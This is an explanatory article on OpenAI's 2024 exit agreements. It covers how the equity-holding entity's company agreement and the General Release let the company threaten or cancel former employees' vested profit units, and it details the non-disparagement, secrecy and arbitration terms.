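# OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to cancel vested equity

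## OpenAI's units, share sales and the events of May 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It gave departing employees exit documents that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign. Piper (2024) made the practice public in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive apologised the next day. Within a week the company had told most former employees that the promise no longer bound them, and in June it changed its rules on selling equity.

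Piper described what a departing employee stood to lose as "likely worth millions of dollars". Staff did not own shares in the ordinary sense, and they could not sell what they did own without OpenAI's permission. Much of the company's hold over former employees came from these two facts.

### Equity pay at a private company

In a second report, also by Piper, Vox explained why equity pay was more complicated at OpenAI than at a public company such as Google. Employees at a public company receive part of their pay as shares, which they can sell on the stock market like any other shareholder.

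Startups more often grant stock options. *Stock Options of Adhesion* (Cable, 2025) describes an option as a contract that lets the employee buy a set number of shares at a set price, normally their value on the day of the grant. Suppose an engineer gets an option on 1,000 shares at $2 each. If another firm later buys the company for $10 a share, the engineer pays $2,000, receives $10,000 and makes $8,000. If the price never rises above $2, the option is worthless. Older and larger startups have moved towards restricted stock units, which are promises of the shares themselves, so they keep some value even when the price stalls or falls.

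Cable cites figures from Carta, a firm that keeps ownership records for startups, in which over 90% of entry-level and mid-level employees received equity, though one person's stake is usually well under 1% of the company. Many of these employees never negotiate the terms or study them closely. Cable compares the paperwork to the standard terms that come with a consumer purchase, and is fairly unworried because a few employees do read the terms and tell others, and companies that care about their reputation tend not to take full advantage of one-sided terms.

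Equity pay usually vests over time, meaning that employees earn it in portions by staying at the company. People in the industry expect to lose any unvested equity if they leave early. But Vox reported that staff tend to assume vested equity is theirs for good, and that a company can't take it back, just as it can't reclaim salary it has already paid. Taking back pay or equity that someone has already earned is called a clawback.

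Even so, vested equity in a private company does not give its owner cash. Dorney (2023), in *Taking Stock of Startup Stock Options*, describes this as a problem of liquidity, meaning how easily an owner can turn an asset into cash. Employees traditionally had to wait until the company listed on a stock exchange or another firm bought it. Dorney writes that companies now stay private more than twice as long as they once did, and that more than 1,200 private companies worldwide had reached valuations above $1 billion. Their employees can hold valuable equity for years without being able to spend it.

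Some companies fill the gap with tender offers. The company finds an investor, agrees a price, and lets holders of vested equity sell some of it before a deadline. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, describes one that OpenAI arranged in December 2024 with SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity at $210 a share. Roughly 400 current and former employees qualified, and each had until 24 December to offer up to $10 million worth. Cable sees these programmes as a good sign for startup employees, since they let employees get some of their money sooner. But the company controls the timing, so an employee who needs cash in a year without a tender offer generally has to wait.

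### OpenAI's structure and its units

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which OpenAI agreed with each of them in advance. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return at most $100 million. One stated aim of the new structure was to attract employees with "startup-like equity". Everyone who signed the investor or employee paperwork accepted that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

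Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, reconstructs OpenAI's corporate structure as of August 2024. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, through intermediate entities. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed more than $13 billion, seems to have held its economic rights in OpenAI Global directly. The nonprofit, the employees and the other investors held theirs through a holding company.

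Employees held their equity through additional entities. Domdomegg's chart *OpenAI corporate structure*, compiled largely from court filings, shows that current and former staff held units in Aestas Management Company, LLC. That company owned Aestas, LLC, which had a stake in the holding company above OpenAI Global. The manager of Aestas, LLC was OpenAI GP, LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned and used to control the for-profit business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The staff's employer and the administrators of their equity therefore answered to the same board.

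Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity, it’s selling shares of profits* explains that OpenAI offered recruits "profit participation units" instead of restricted stock units or options. Each unit was a claim on part of any future profits. A notice on the first page of Aestas' *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement*, dated 10 April 2023, warned holders that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. Reporters often call the units shares or stock, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

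The Aestas agreement used a vesting schedule common among startups. A quarter of the grant vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly parts over the next three years. An employee granted 480 units would have 120 vested after one year, and 10 more would vest each month after that. If the employee left after two and a half years, 300 units would have vested and the company would cancel the other 180, which is normal. The 2024 dispute was about vested units, which the same agreement also allowed the company to cancel in some circumstances.

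Holders could not transfer units without the company's prior consent, and any transfer that broke the rules was void. Under the agreement, vested units "may be eligible" for sale in a tender offer, but the manager set the price, the timing and the number of units, and chose who could take part. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), tender offers were the only way to get cash in the near term, because OpenAI had no stock-market listing in prospect and was too expensive for anyone to buy outright. OpenAI had held three rounds by then: in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024.

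Those sales also gave OpenAI a valuation, even though it had no public share price. The valuation was the price a buyer paid for a small stake, scaled up to the whole company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) put it at $86 billion for the third round, in a deal that the investment firm Thrive Capital was to lead. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) still gave it as "over $80 billion" that June. At that price, even a modest number of units could be worth a great deal of money to someone who had joined early, provided the company let them sell.

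Staff no longer hold units of this kind. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and according to its *Our structure*, all equity holders now own the same ordinary stock in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls.

### What people sign when they leave

A release of claims is a waiver of a departing employee's right to sue the employer over things that happened up to the day of departure, such as wrongful dismissal or discrimination. A general release covers claims of every kind. A plain release does not stop the employee from talking after leaving. OpenAI's document was titled "General Release" but also contained promises about future conduct.

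A non-disparagement clause is a promise of that second sort, in which the leaver agrees not to make statements that damage the company. Such a clause commonly covers true statements and honest opinions as well as false statements, so it restricts much more speech than defamation law does. Some of these clauses bind only the leaver, but in a mutual agreement the company makes the same promise.

"Confidentiality" can refer to two different duties here. Technology workers commonly promise, when they join a company, to protect information such as code and unreleased plans, and that duty continues after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, left OpenAI without signing its exit documents, but The Decoder reported that he still could not say everything he knew because of what he had signed when OpenAI hired him. A confidentiality clause in exit documents can also cover the documents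 themselves, so that former employees may not tell anyone what they agreed to. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a former employee has no complaints or has promised not to voice them.

Much of this is routine. Nondisclosure terms are standard at many technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). American employers also often ask departing employees to sign a release of claims, sometimes with a non-disparagement clause. In exchange, they usually offer severance, which is some weeks or months of pay that the company does not otherwise owe. Someone who refuses to sign loses the severance but normally keeps their vested equity.

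OpenAI's version departed from the custom because departing employees could lose equity they already had. Piper said it was unusual to put vested equity at risk this way, even in Silicon Valley, where nondisclosure agreements are common. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

### April to June 2024

Two prominent departures prompted the first report. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike together led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both left on Tuesday 14 May, according to RetailWire's *Sam Altman Reponds to Employee Equity Issues* (2024). Sutskever posted a warm farewell. Leike's first message was "I resigned", and he waited until Friday to add that he thought the company had drifted away from a focus on safety. Outsiders guessed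 at the reasons, partly because hardly any former employees were talking.

That same Friday, Piper offered an explanation for the silence. The exit agreement, which Piper had seen, barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed that he gave up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

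After publication, OpenAI told Piper in a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

| Date in 2024 | Event | Reported by |
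|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI without signing the exit documents. | The Decoder |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave. | RetailWire |
| 17 May | Vox publishes its first report on the exit agreement. | Piper |
| 18 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posts an apology on X. | Vox |
| 22 May | Vox publishes a second report, based on leaked company documents. | Vox |
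| 23 May | OpenAI notifies former employees that it will not cancel vested units, and confirms that it is releasing most of them from their non-disparagement promises. | Bloomberg |
| Week of 17 June | OpenAI tells holders of its equity that current and former staff will have the same sales limit in tender offers. | CNBC |

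## How the company agreement let OpenAI cancel vested units

OpenAI's power over vested units came largely from the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the entity through which staff held their equity. Sam Altman signed it on 10 April 2023, and Business Insider reported in May 2024 that Vox had obtained and published it. Vox posted the front page, the signature page and nine pages on transfers and withdrawals. Those pages gave the company several ways to take vested units or stop their owner from cashing them in. It could cancel them if a leaver failed to sign a release, cancel them after removing a holder on certain grounds, buy them without the holder's agreement, or exclude the holder from tender offers. The published pages do not mention criticism of the company.

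In a hypothetical case, an engineer receives 4,000 units worth $500 each and resigns after 30 months. On the four-year vesting schedule, 2,500 units worth $1.25 million have vested and 1,500 units worth $750,000 have not.

### Becoming a "Withdrawn Member"

The owners of a limited liability company are its members, and the company agreement sets out their rights. Under section 7.3, a member of Aestas, LLC could not withdraw without the company's consent, which the company could refuse for any reason. The company could require a member to withdraw on any of six grounds, one of which was that the person no longer worked for OpenAI.

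That ground left the decision to the company, so leaving the job did not automatically end anyone's membership. But in its termination letter for departing staff, OpenAI (2024) declared the recipient a "Withdrawn Member" from their last day, regardless of the other agreements. Under the company agreement, they had 60 days from that date to sign a release.

Sections 7.4 and 7.8 treated a withdrawn member as an "assignee", someone who holds the economic rights to a stake without being a member. Assignees still received their share of profits and payouts, but they could not vote, help run the company, see its books or present themselves as members. They also still had to obey the parts of the agreement that protected the company. An assignee who suspected they had been underpaid could hire an independent accounting firm to review the financial statements, at their own expense and at most once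 a year. The firm could tell them only whether they had received everything due to them.

None of this reduced the paper value of the engineer's units, which was still $1.25 million. But section 7.4 also ruled out any payment on departure. The engineer left with a claim on future profits, but with no cash for it and no right to see the company's accounts.

Staff held their units through Aestas Management Company, so several clauses applied on a "Look Through Basis". When an employee left, the company treated only that employee's share of the management company's stake as withdrawn, and everyone else's membership continued.

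### The ordinary loss of unvested units

The engineer also lost the 1,500 unvested units. Section 7.5(b) set the usual four-year vesting schedule, though the company could agree to different terms with an individual. Any balance a departing member had built up on unvested units went back into a common pool, which the company divided among the remaining holders in proportion to their stakes.

The vesting rules would look normal at most startups, except for one term that worked against people who left. Their share of future profits shrank as soon as they left, but their share of any "Extraordinary Loss" did not shrink for two years. The definition of "Extraordinary Loss" is not public, so it's hard to judge how much anyone stood to lose.

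### The release clause

Section 7.5(c), headed "Release of Claims", gave a withdrawn member 60 days to sign and deliver a general release. If they didn't, all their units, including vested ones, were reduced to zero, effective the day they left. For the engineer, missing the deadline meant losing $1.25 million. If a member died, their estate had to sign the release.

The agreement provided that the units "shall be cancelled", which made cancellation automatic rather than optional for the company. If OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested units, as it said in May 2024, it chose not to apply the clause to people who did not sign. A departing employee reading the agreement in 2023 had no way to know that OpenAI would make that choice.

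The company could also demand money back. Because the cancellation took effect from the departure date, a leaver who did not sign had to return any payouts they were no longer entitled to. This most likely meant only payouts made after that date. If Aestas had paid out $10 per unit three weeks after the engineer resigned, the engineer would have owed $25,000. If the payout was property, such as securities, the leaver had to make up any fall in its value. Someone who received property worth $25,000 and returned it when it was worth $15,000 would still owe $10,000 in cash.

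The release that section 7.5(c) describes is nearly harmless. It waives claims against "the Company and the other Members" over matters relating to the company, up to the time of departure. "The Company" here is evidently Aestas, LLC, since the agreement refers separately to the employer, OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Read literally, the clause required departing employees to give up complaints about the equity entity, such as an argument over a missed payout, so someone with no complaint about Aestas would have lost nothing by signing. It did not require them to give up a discrimination claim against their employer or to promise anything about what they would say in future.

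The problem was a later sentence that required each release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". Section 7.1 set a less strict standard for documents transferring units, which had only to be "reasonably satisfactory" to the company. The release clause omitted "reasonably", so someone leaving OpenAI who disliked its document could not be confident that any other version would count.

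The clause set some limits on what the company could demand. A release could not reduce a leaver's right to indemnification, the company's promise to cover certain losses or legal costs. It also could not take away payouts that the company had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and it had to preserve the leaver's rights "in respect of actions or omissions that occur after" the departure.

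How far that final protection conflicts with a lifelong promise of silence depends on whose actions it covers. The drafters were probably thinking of the company's actions, and wanted a departing employee to be able to sue if, say, Aestas withheld a payout the following year. A former employee could argue that it also covers their own actions, including speech, and that the company had no right to restrict them through a release. OpenAI could reply that the protection concerns only the waiver of claims and doesn't affect other promises in the same document.

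Much therefore depends on what "acceptable" allowed. If it let the company settle only the wording of a waiver, OpenAI could not use this clause to require a non-disparagement promise from staff who wanted to keep their vested units. But if it allowed any terms the company liked, staff had to sign whatever OpenAI gave them to keep those units, and vesting gave them little protection. The narrower reading fits the heading and the description of the release better, but OpenAI acted on the broader one. Its General Release offered departing employees their own vested units in return for a signature, and added a non-disparagement clause and a duty to keep the terms secret. It is unclear whether a court would have enforced those additions.

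A commenter on the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, who disclaimed any legal training, called the arrangement "a trick" and thought leavers could get around it. The commenter suggested that they have a lawyer draft a plain general release that met the clause's requirements, then sign it and deliver it to the company. Sending something made sense, because a leaver who sent nothing had clearly failed to meet the condition. But the commenter had seen only part of the agreement, and seems to have missed how easily the company could call such a release unacceptable. The engineer would have risked $1.25 million on how a court or an arbitrator interpreted one word.

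### Cancellation after removal

Under section 7.5(d), the company could cancel a person's units even if they had signed a release, but only after removing them as a member on particular grounds. The end of their employment was not one of those grounds. Vox described the power more broadly, as applying to "any employee who is terminated by the company".

| Ground for removal in section 7.3(b) | Did 7.5(d) allow cancellation of vested units? |
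|---|---|
| (1) Neither the person nor a "Family Affiliate" still works for OpenAI | No |
| (2) The company decides in good faith that the person's full membership would be "materially adverse" to it or its affiliates, or "Cause" exists | Yes |
| (3) The person used or disclosed information in breach of section 6.9 | No |
| (4) The person's membership would break the law or create serious legal, tax or regulatory burdens | No |
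| (5) The person joined in breach of the transfer rules, or broke certain formal assurances | Yes |
| (6) More than ten people, or a higher number the company has agreed to, have a stake in the person's holding | Yes |

An ordinary layoff therefore did not put an employee's vested units at risk under this clause. The grounds about transfer rules and the number of owners are technical and would rarely apply to an employee who simply held their own units.

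The "materially adverse" ground is much broader. The company only had to decide, in good faith, that keeping someone as a full member would harm its interests or those of an affiliate, which presumably includes OpenAI's operating business. It did not have to show that the person had done anything wrong. A researcher whose public warnings alarmed customers or investors might well have met this test. The same ground also covered "Cause", which contracts often define as a list of serious misconduct such as fraud, but this agreement's definition is not public. Leaking secrets is not a listed ground for cancellation, but the company could usually have called a serious leak materially adverse. So Vox overstated what the clause covered but was right to find it alarming.

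A member facing removal on this ground had few procedural protections. The company had to consult the member and give them time to fix the problem only when it relied on the legal and regulatory ground, and it never had to allow more than 30 days. It had to act in good faith when deciding to remove someone as "materially adverse", but once it had removed them, it could cancel their units at its "sole and absolute discretion".

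Cancellation after a removal could also take effect earlier than cancellation for a missing release, because it dated from the act or omission that led to the removal. If the engineer committed the act in month 20 and the company found out in month 30, the company could cancel every unit as of month 20, including those already vested by then, and the engineer would have to repay any payouts received after month 20.

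It is less clear whether the company could use this clause against someone who had already left. OpenAI's termination letter made people withdrawn members because their employment had ended, and the end of employment was not a ground for cancellation. Section 7.3(b) covered the removal of members, and by then they were no longer members. A former employee who signed a release and criticised OpenAI a year later would have had a decent argument that section 7.5(d) did not apply, although the General Release had its own penalty for breach.

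### A forced purchase, and the fear of a price of $0

Section 7.8(g) clearly applied to withdrawn members, because it covered all assignees and every withdrawn member was one. It let the company buy an assignee's interest, or cause its sale, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion". The company had to pay cash equal to the interest's "Fair Market Value". Withdrawn members could not require the company to buy their interests, since section 7.4 denied them any claim to a buyout. OpenAI later gave up its power under section 7.8(g).

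At a fair price, the engineer would have received $1.25 million in cash. Many people with equity in a private company would welcome that, but the engineer would have given up any later rise in value. The employee sale that Bloomberg reported in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and by December Fortune (2024) reported a valuation of $157 billion. If the engineer's units had risen at the same rate, a forced purchase at the February price would have paid $1.25 million for a holding worth about $2.3 million ten months later.

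The greater fear was that OpenAI would set the price at zero. Staff had filed tax forms that valued their new grants at $0, and if that figure counted as Fair Market Value, the company could take back vested units without paying for them. OpenAI could still call this a purchase, but the engineer would lose the full $1.25 million.

A zero on those forms has an ordinary explanation. A unit gave a claim only on future profits, so its holder would normally have received nothing if the company had closed on the day of the grant. American tax practice commonly values new profits interests this way, so that employees do not owe tax on money they have not received and may never receive. Sherwood News points out that units in a company that never made a profit would have no intrinsic value, and OpenAI was then facing a possible loss of $5 billion for the year.

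But a unit's value can change in the two or three years after it is granted. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), an article for experts who calculate losses in court cases, stresses how much can depend on the date of a valuation. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion at the end of March 2026. A valuation of zero when someone joined is therefore poor evidence of what their units were worth when they left.

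Recent sales are better evidence. The same article describes sales of existing private-company shares as the most direct observable sign of what buyers and sellers think those shares are worth. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, reported that investors in an earlier OpenAI tender offer bought employees' units at a price implying a valuation of roughly $27 billion. The sale at an $86 billion valuation took place in February 2024, so it would have been very hard to argue in the dispute that May that the units were worth nothing. National Law Review warns that prices in thin markets can stray from underlying value, but that would at most justify valuing the units somewhat below the sale price.

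Some doubt remains because "Fair Market Value" is a defined term in the agreement, and Vox did not publish the definition. If the term has its ordinary meaning, roughly the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, a purchase at $0 would have been a plain breach. But the value could have been much lower if the definition let the manager set it, or based it on what a holder would receive if the company closed that day.

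One piece of weak evidence supports the ordinary meaning. The agreement uses the same term to value property that leavers have to pay back, where a low figure would hurt the company, so the drafters had some reason to write a neutral definition. That would not have been much comfort to somebody with most of their savings in units. A price of zero looks unlikely, but no outsider can rule it out without the definition.

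### Permission to sell

OpenAI could also make vested units worthless in practice without cancelling or buying them. Section 7.2 let it refuse any private sale. Section 7.9 let the manager choose who took part in tender offers and set no standard for that choice, such as good faith or equal treatment of people with identical units.

An engineer whom the manager excluded from a sale would still own 2,500 units worth $1.25 million on paper but would get no cash from them. The manager could exclude the engineer from one sale or from all of them. The engineer could wait for payouts from profits, but the notice at the front of the Aestas, LLC agreement warned that the company was free to reinvest its cash flow without any obligation to members.

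Section 7.1 barred transfers that would have given Aestas more than 2,000 holders of record or turned it into a publicly traded partnership, because either could bring heavier regulation or tax. These limits gave the company good reason to approve each buyer and restrict the number of trades, but they don't explain why it needed the power to admit one former employee to a sale and turn away another with the same units.

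This power was also the easiest to reconcile with OpenAI's public assurances. Vox pointed out that the company could exclude someone from every future sale and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back vested equity. Former employees told Vox that the agreement gave OpenAI so many ways to retaliate that giving up any one of them was not very reassuring.

### The documents that are still missing

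It is hard to know exactly how far these powers went because some of the relevant terms are unpublished. The public does not have the definitions of "Fair Market Value" and "Cause", section 6.9 (whose breach was a ground for removal), section 10.29 (which governs how the rules passed through to individual staff) or the separate agreement for Aestas Management Company. According to National Law Review, OpenAI has also not disclosed the size of individual grants, the caps on their profits or the periods during which holders could not sell.

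The most important missing documents are the Unit Grant Agreements, the contracts under which each employee received their units. When OpenAI told departing employees that they had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, its termination letter cited section 4 of those agreements as its authority, rather than section 7.5(c) of the company agreement. The General Release likewise let people keep their vested units "pursuant to the terms of the applicable Unit Grant Agreements".

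If section 4 explicitly required a non-disparagement promise, staff had accepted that condition when they took their units, and OpenAI's position was much stronger than the company agreement alone suggests. If it mentioned only a release of claims, OpenAI had little to rely on except the word "acceptable". The termination letter suggests the second, because it describes the section 4 requirement only as "a release of claims agreement". But the letter was a brief notice and may not have repeated every condition in the contract.

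## What the general release required of departing staff

OpenAI's General Release ran to 25 paragraphs and required much more of departing staff than the waiver of claims described in the company agreement. Employees who signed it also promised to keep its terms secret and avoid harmful criticism of the company, and they agreed that OpenAI could take back their vested units if they broke the release.

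### The letter and the two deadlines

Departing staff received a short termination letter before the release, with the subject line "Notice of Change in Employment Status". The published copy is for someone who resigned. Most of it covers final pay, expense claims, health insurance, and returning the laptop and key card. The 60-day demand for "a release of claims agreement", which OpenAI would provide "if applicable", appears in the middle.

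The letter did not mention criticism or secrecy, so an employee could reasonably have expected a plain waiver of claims.

The release had a much shorter deadline. Paragraph 24 made it void if the employee did not sign within seven days, presumably of receiving it, though OpenAI did not specify. An employee who spent three weeks finding a lawyer would still have had 39 of the 60 days left, but no valid document to sign. They would have had to ask OpenAI for another copy, or write their own release and hope the company accepted it.

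The release looks like an older form adapted in a hurry. Paragraphs 4 and 8 are blank. Paragraph 2 makes the employee's units depend on the "non-revocation" of the agreement, but no paragraph gives anyone a right to revoke it. Paragraph 11 sets penalties for breaking "non-competition" and "non-solicitation" obligations, though neither has its own clause. Other paragraphs protect OpenAI's dealings with "founders" and "portfolio companies", terms that sound more like an investment firm's than an AI lab's. That might explain why some of the wording is so broad, but employees still had to sign the release as written.

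### Vested units as the only payment

Paragraph 1 lists only one thing the employee got "in consideration for this Agreement", which was to keep any units that had vested by their last day. Consideration is the legal term for what one side gives in return for the other's promises.

OpenAI offered no severance in the general release, and the employee gave up any claim to it in paragraph 6. Someone who left before their first anniversary would normally have had no vested units, so under the release's terms they got nothing. Vox wrote that using vested equity as consideration crossed a line that many people in tech consider "close to sacred".

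Paragraph 2 then changed how OpenAI could describe the units. The employee agreed that "payment" in the release could include equity, that they had no claim to any OpenAI equity outside paragraph 1, and that they would keep their units only while the agreement remained effective. The engineer in the earlier example had earned vested units worth $1.25 million by working, subject to the 60-day condition. Once the engineer signed, OpenAI could call those units a payment for the engineer's promises and ask for them back if the engineer broke the agreement.

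### The claims an employee gave up

In paragraph 6, the employee released OpenAI from all claims over anything that had happened up to the date of the agreement. The release also protected the company's directors, staff, investors, affiliates and lawyers. Unlike the clause in the Aestas, LLC agreement, it covered claims against the employer itself. It could also cover claims over something the company did between the employee's last day and the day they signed.

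The list of claims is long. It includes discrimination, unpaid wages, defamation, fraud, retaliation and "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)".

The whistleblowing item barred lawsuits over past events, not reports of wrongdoing. Suppose a manager demoted an engineer in March for reporting a security flaw, and the engineer signed the release in June. The engineer could no longer sue over the demotion, but could still sue if OpenAI retaliated again in July, because the release did not cover later conduct.

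Paragraph 7 extended the waiver to claims the employee did not know about. California law normally keeps unknown claims out of a general release if knowing about them would have made a real difference to the settlement. The employee gave up that protection, as people who sign releases in California often do. An engineer who discovered two years later that OpenAI had paid them less because of their sex would already have given up that claim.

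The release did not cover a few claims that employees cannot legally waive, such as unemployment insurance, workers' compensation and repayment of necessary work expenses. OpenAI waived none of its own claims against the employee in return, and in paragraph 15 it denied any wrongdoing.

Paragraph 5 allowed the employee to file charges with state or federal agencies and take part in their investigations, despite a general promise not to bring released claims. OpenAI named two examples, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination complaints, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' rights to organise.

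But the employee gave up any money that might result. If the discrimination agency won the engineer $40,000 in back pay, the engineer had agreed not to take it. The release is less clear about the rewards some agencies pay to informants. Paragraph 5 covers "any monetary or other recovery" when an agency pursues claims on the employee's behalf, while a similar sentence in paragraph 20 covers only further recovery "from OpenAI". A reward from the agency's own funds probably falls outside both, though an employee without a lawyer could easily have thought otherwise.

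### Secrecy about the release itself

Under paragraph 10, the employee had to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". They could tell only a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser and their immediate family, which meant a spouse or domestic partner, parents and children. The employee was also liable if any of these people passed the terms on.

Employees could still disclose the terms when the law required it or when they needed to in a dispute over an alleged breach, and they kept any labour rights that they could not waive by contract. They could also disclose information about sexual harassment or abuse, unless they were the accused harasser.

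Piper wrote that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it", a sentence that Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog. Paragraph 10 is worded more narrowly. It protects the "terms" and the "monetary settlement amount", while lawyers who want to hide a contract completely often write "the existence and terms". Read literally, the clause allowed former employees to say that they had signed a release when they left.

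But almost any more useful statement would have been a breach. A person who told a journalist that they had signed a non-disparagement agreement would have disclosed one of the release's terms. Even calling the document an "NDA" would have revealed the secrecy clause, since its title is only "General Release". Piper's sentence slightly overstates what the contract says, but it describes well how little a signer could safely admit.

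OpenAI could have made a second argument from paragraph 12, which protects the company's "proprietary information". Its examples include "policies", "practices" and "contract provisions", and a standard exit agreement might count as any of these. But the main definition covers information the employee became aware of while working at OpenAI, and some people may have first seen the release after their last day.

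At least one former employee thought they were forbidden to acknowledge their non-disparagement promise even after OpenAI told them they were released from it. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 forum post about who might still be bound, they said they stayed quiet until the company's HR department gave them permission to mention the promise. They had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and signed an earlier agreement, which may have had different wording. The comment is therefore weak evidence about the 2024 text, but it shows how a careful person might behave under a clause like this.

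### Secrecy about the company

Paragraph 12 also barred employees from ever using or disclosing OpenAI's proprietary information without written consent from its chief operating officer. Staff had made a similar promise when they joined, in an agreement cited in the release as Exhibit A. Paragraph 12 added its own definition of proprietary information, with examples as vague as "staffing" and "philosophies". It's hard to know whether this definition widened the earlier duty, because Exhibit A is missing from the published copy.

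The confidentiality duty was possibly a bigger obstacle than the ban on criticism for somebody who wanted to warn the public about OpenAI. One former employee who signed the release argued in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that this duty already blocked any criticism based on what people had seen inside the company. On that view, the non-disparagement clause affected only criticism based on public information. Paragraph 13 also required departing staff to return all company documents, which would have left them with few papers to support their account.

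### Criticism and interference

The non-disparagement clause, in paragraph 14, barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or the other people and firms the release protected. But it covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

Like many such clauses, paragraph 14 has no exception for accurate statements or honest opinions. What it prohibits therefore depends largely on the words "reasonably calculated", which have at least two plausible meanings. They could mean that a former employee broke the promise only by trying to damage OpenAI, or that a statement likely to damage it was enough, which might cover any serious and persuasive criticism.

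The phrase "in a manner" helps the employee somewhat, because it suggests that how a person criticised the company mattered as well as what they said. The signer who wrote about the confidentiality duty recalled assuming that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed, because the alternative seemed absurd. That reading is sensible, but OpenAI did not write the exception down, though it easily could have.

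Two later paragraphs made the uncertainty worse for employees. Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, but in paragraph 22 the parties agreed to follow the release's plain meaning and not to read it "strictly for or against" either of them. In paragraph 16 the employee confirmed not having relied on any statement outside the document. If an HR manager had told the engineer that OpenAI would never pursue honest criticism, the engineer would have had trouble using that assurance later.

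Piper reported that the non-disparagement promise bound people for the rest of their lives. Paragraph 14 does not contain those words, or anything like the "now and forever" of paragraph 10, but Piper's description is a fair inference because the paragraph has no end date and nothing else in the release would have ended the promise. Paragraph 17 also makes the agreement binding on the employee's heirs, but that is a stock phrase, and it is difficult to imagine OpenAI enforcing the promise against an heir.

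OpenAI included exceptions for unwaivable labour rights and for compliance with laws and valid official orders. An employee who received such an order could disclose only what it required and had to notify OpenAI's HR department promptly. The labour exception mentions "protected concerted activity", which broadly means workers acting together over their pay or working conditions, typically through something like a joint complaint about long hours. A lone researcher's warning that a model could help someone make a weapon would be much harder to fit under this exception, since it concerns danger to the public.

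The published release was not a mutual agreement.

Paragraph 14 also contains a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with certain groups. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted this as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed one of these agreements, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. An update to the post on 1 June acknowledged that he might be right.

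Hilton's reading is better. The clause lists current and prospective employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors and investors, but leaves out customers, regulators and the press. A ban on everything that could make OpenAI less valuable would probably include them. Still, the clause isn't limited to poaching, and the words "reasonably calculated to harm" don't apply to it. An engineer who privately advised a job candidate to turn OpenAI down might have broken it without saying anything derogatory.

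### What a breach could cost

Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could seek damages and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) if an employee broke the promises about secrecy, company information or disparagement. If it established a breach, it could also recover its reasonable legal fees and "any payments made to Employee under this Agreement", including equity. As paragraph 2 defined "payment", the only payment under the agreement was the employee's own vested units.

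The sentence about recovering payments refers to "a breach of this Agreement". It doesn't require the breach to be serious, and nothing in the paragraph scales the penalty to the harm. Under a literal reading, the engineer could have lost $1.25 million because their father described the terms to a neighbour, though it's doubtful that anyone would have enforced the clause that harshly.

OpenAI had to prove the breach, which gave signers more protection than they had under the company agreement's rules on tender offers. Paragraph 11 doesn't mention the money from units that the employee had already sold, though OpenAI might have demanded it.

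*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* warned that a critical blog post could in principle make its writer liable for more than they owned. Paragraph 11 has no cap on damages, but OpenAI would normally have had to show how much the post had cost it, which would be very difficult for a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion. The loss of equity was the more realistic threat, because OpenAI could recover the units by showing only that the employee had broken the agreement.

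Paragraph 20 required disputes to go to private arbitration. Both sides gave up their right to a judge or jury, and an arbitrator in San Francisco would make a final decision under California law. The two sides would split the cost of the arbitration evenly, and the loser would pay the winner's legal fees unless the law forbade it. If each side spent $150,000 on lawyers and the engineer lost, the engineer would owe $300,000 in legal fees plus half the cost of the arbitration, and would also lose the units.

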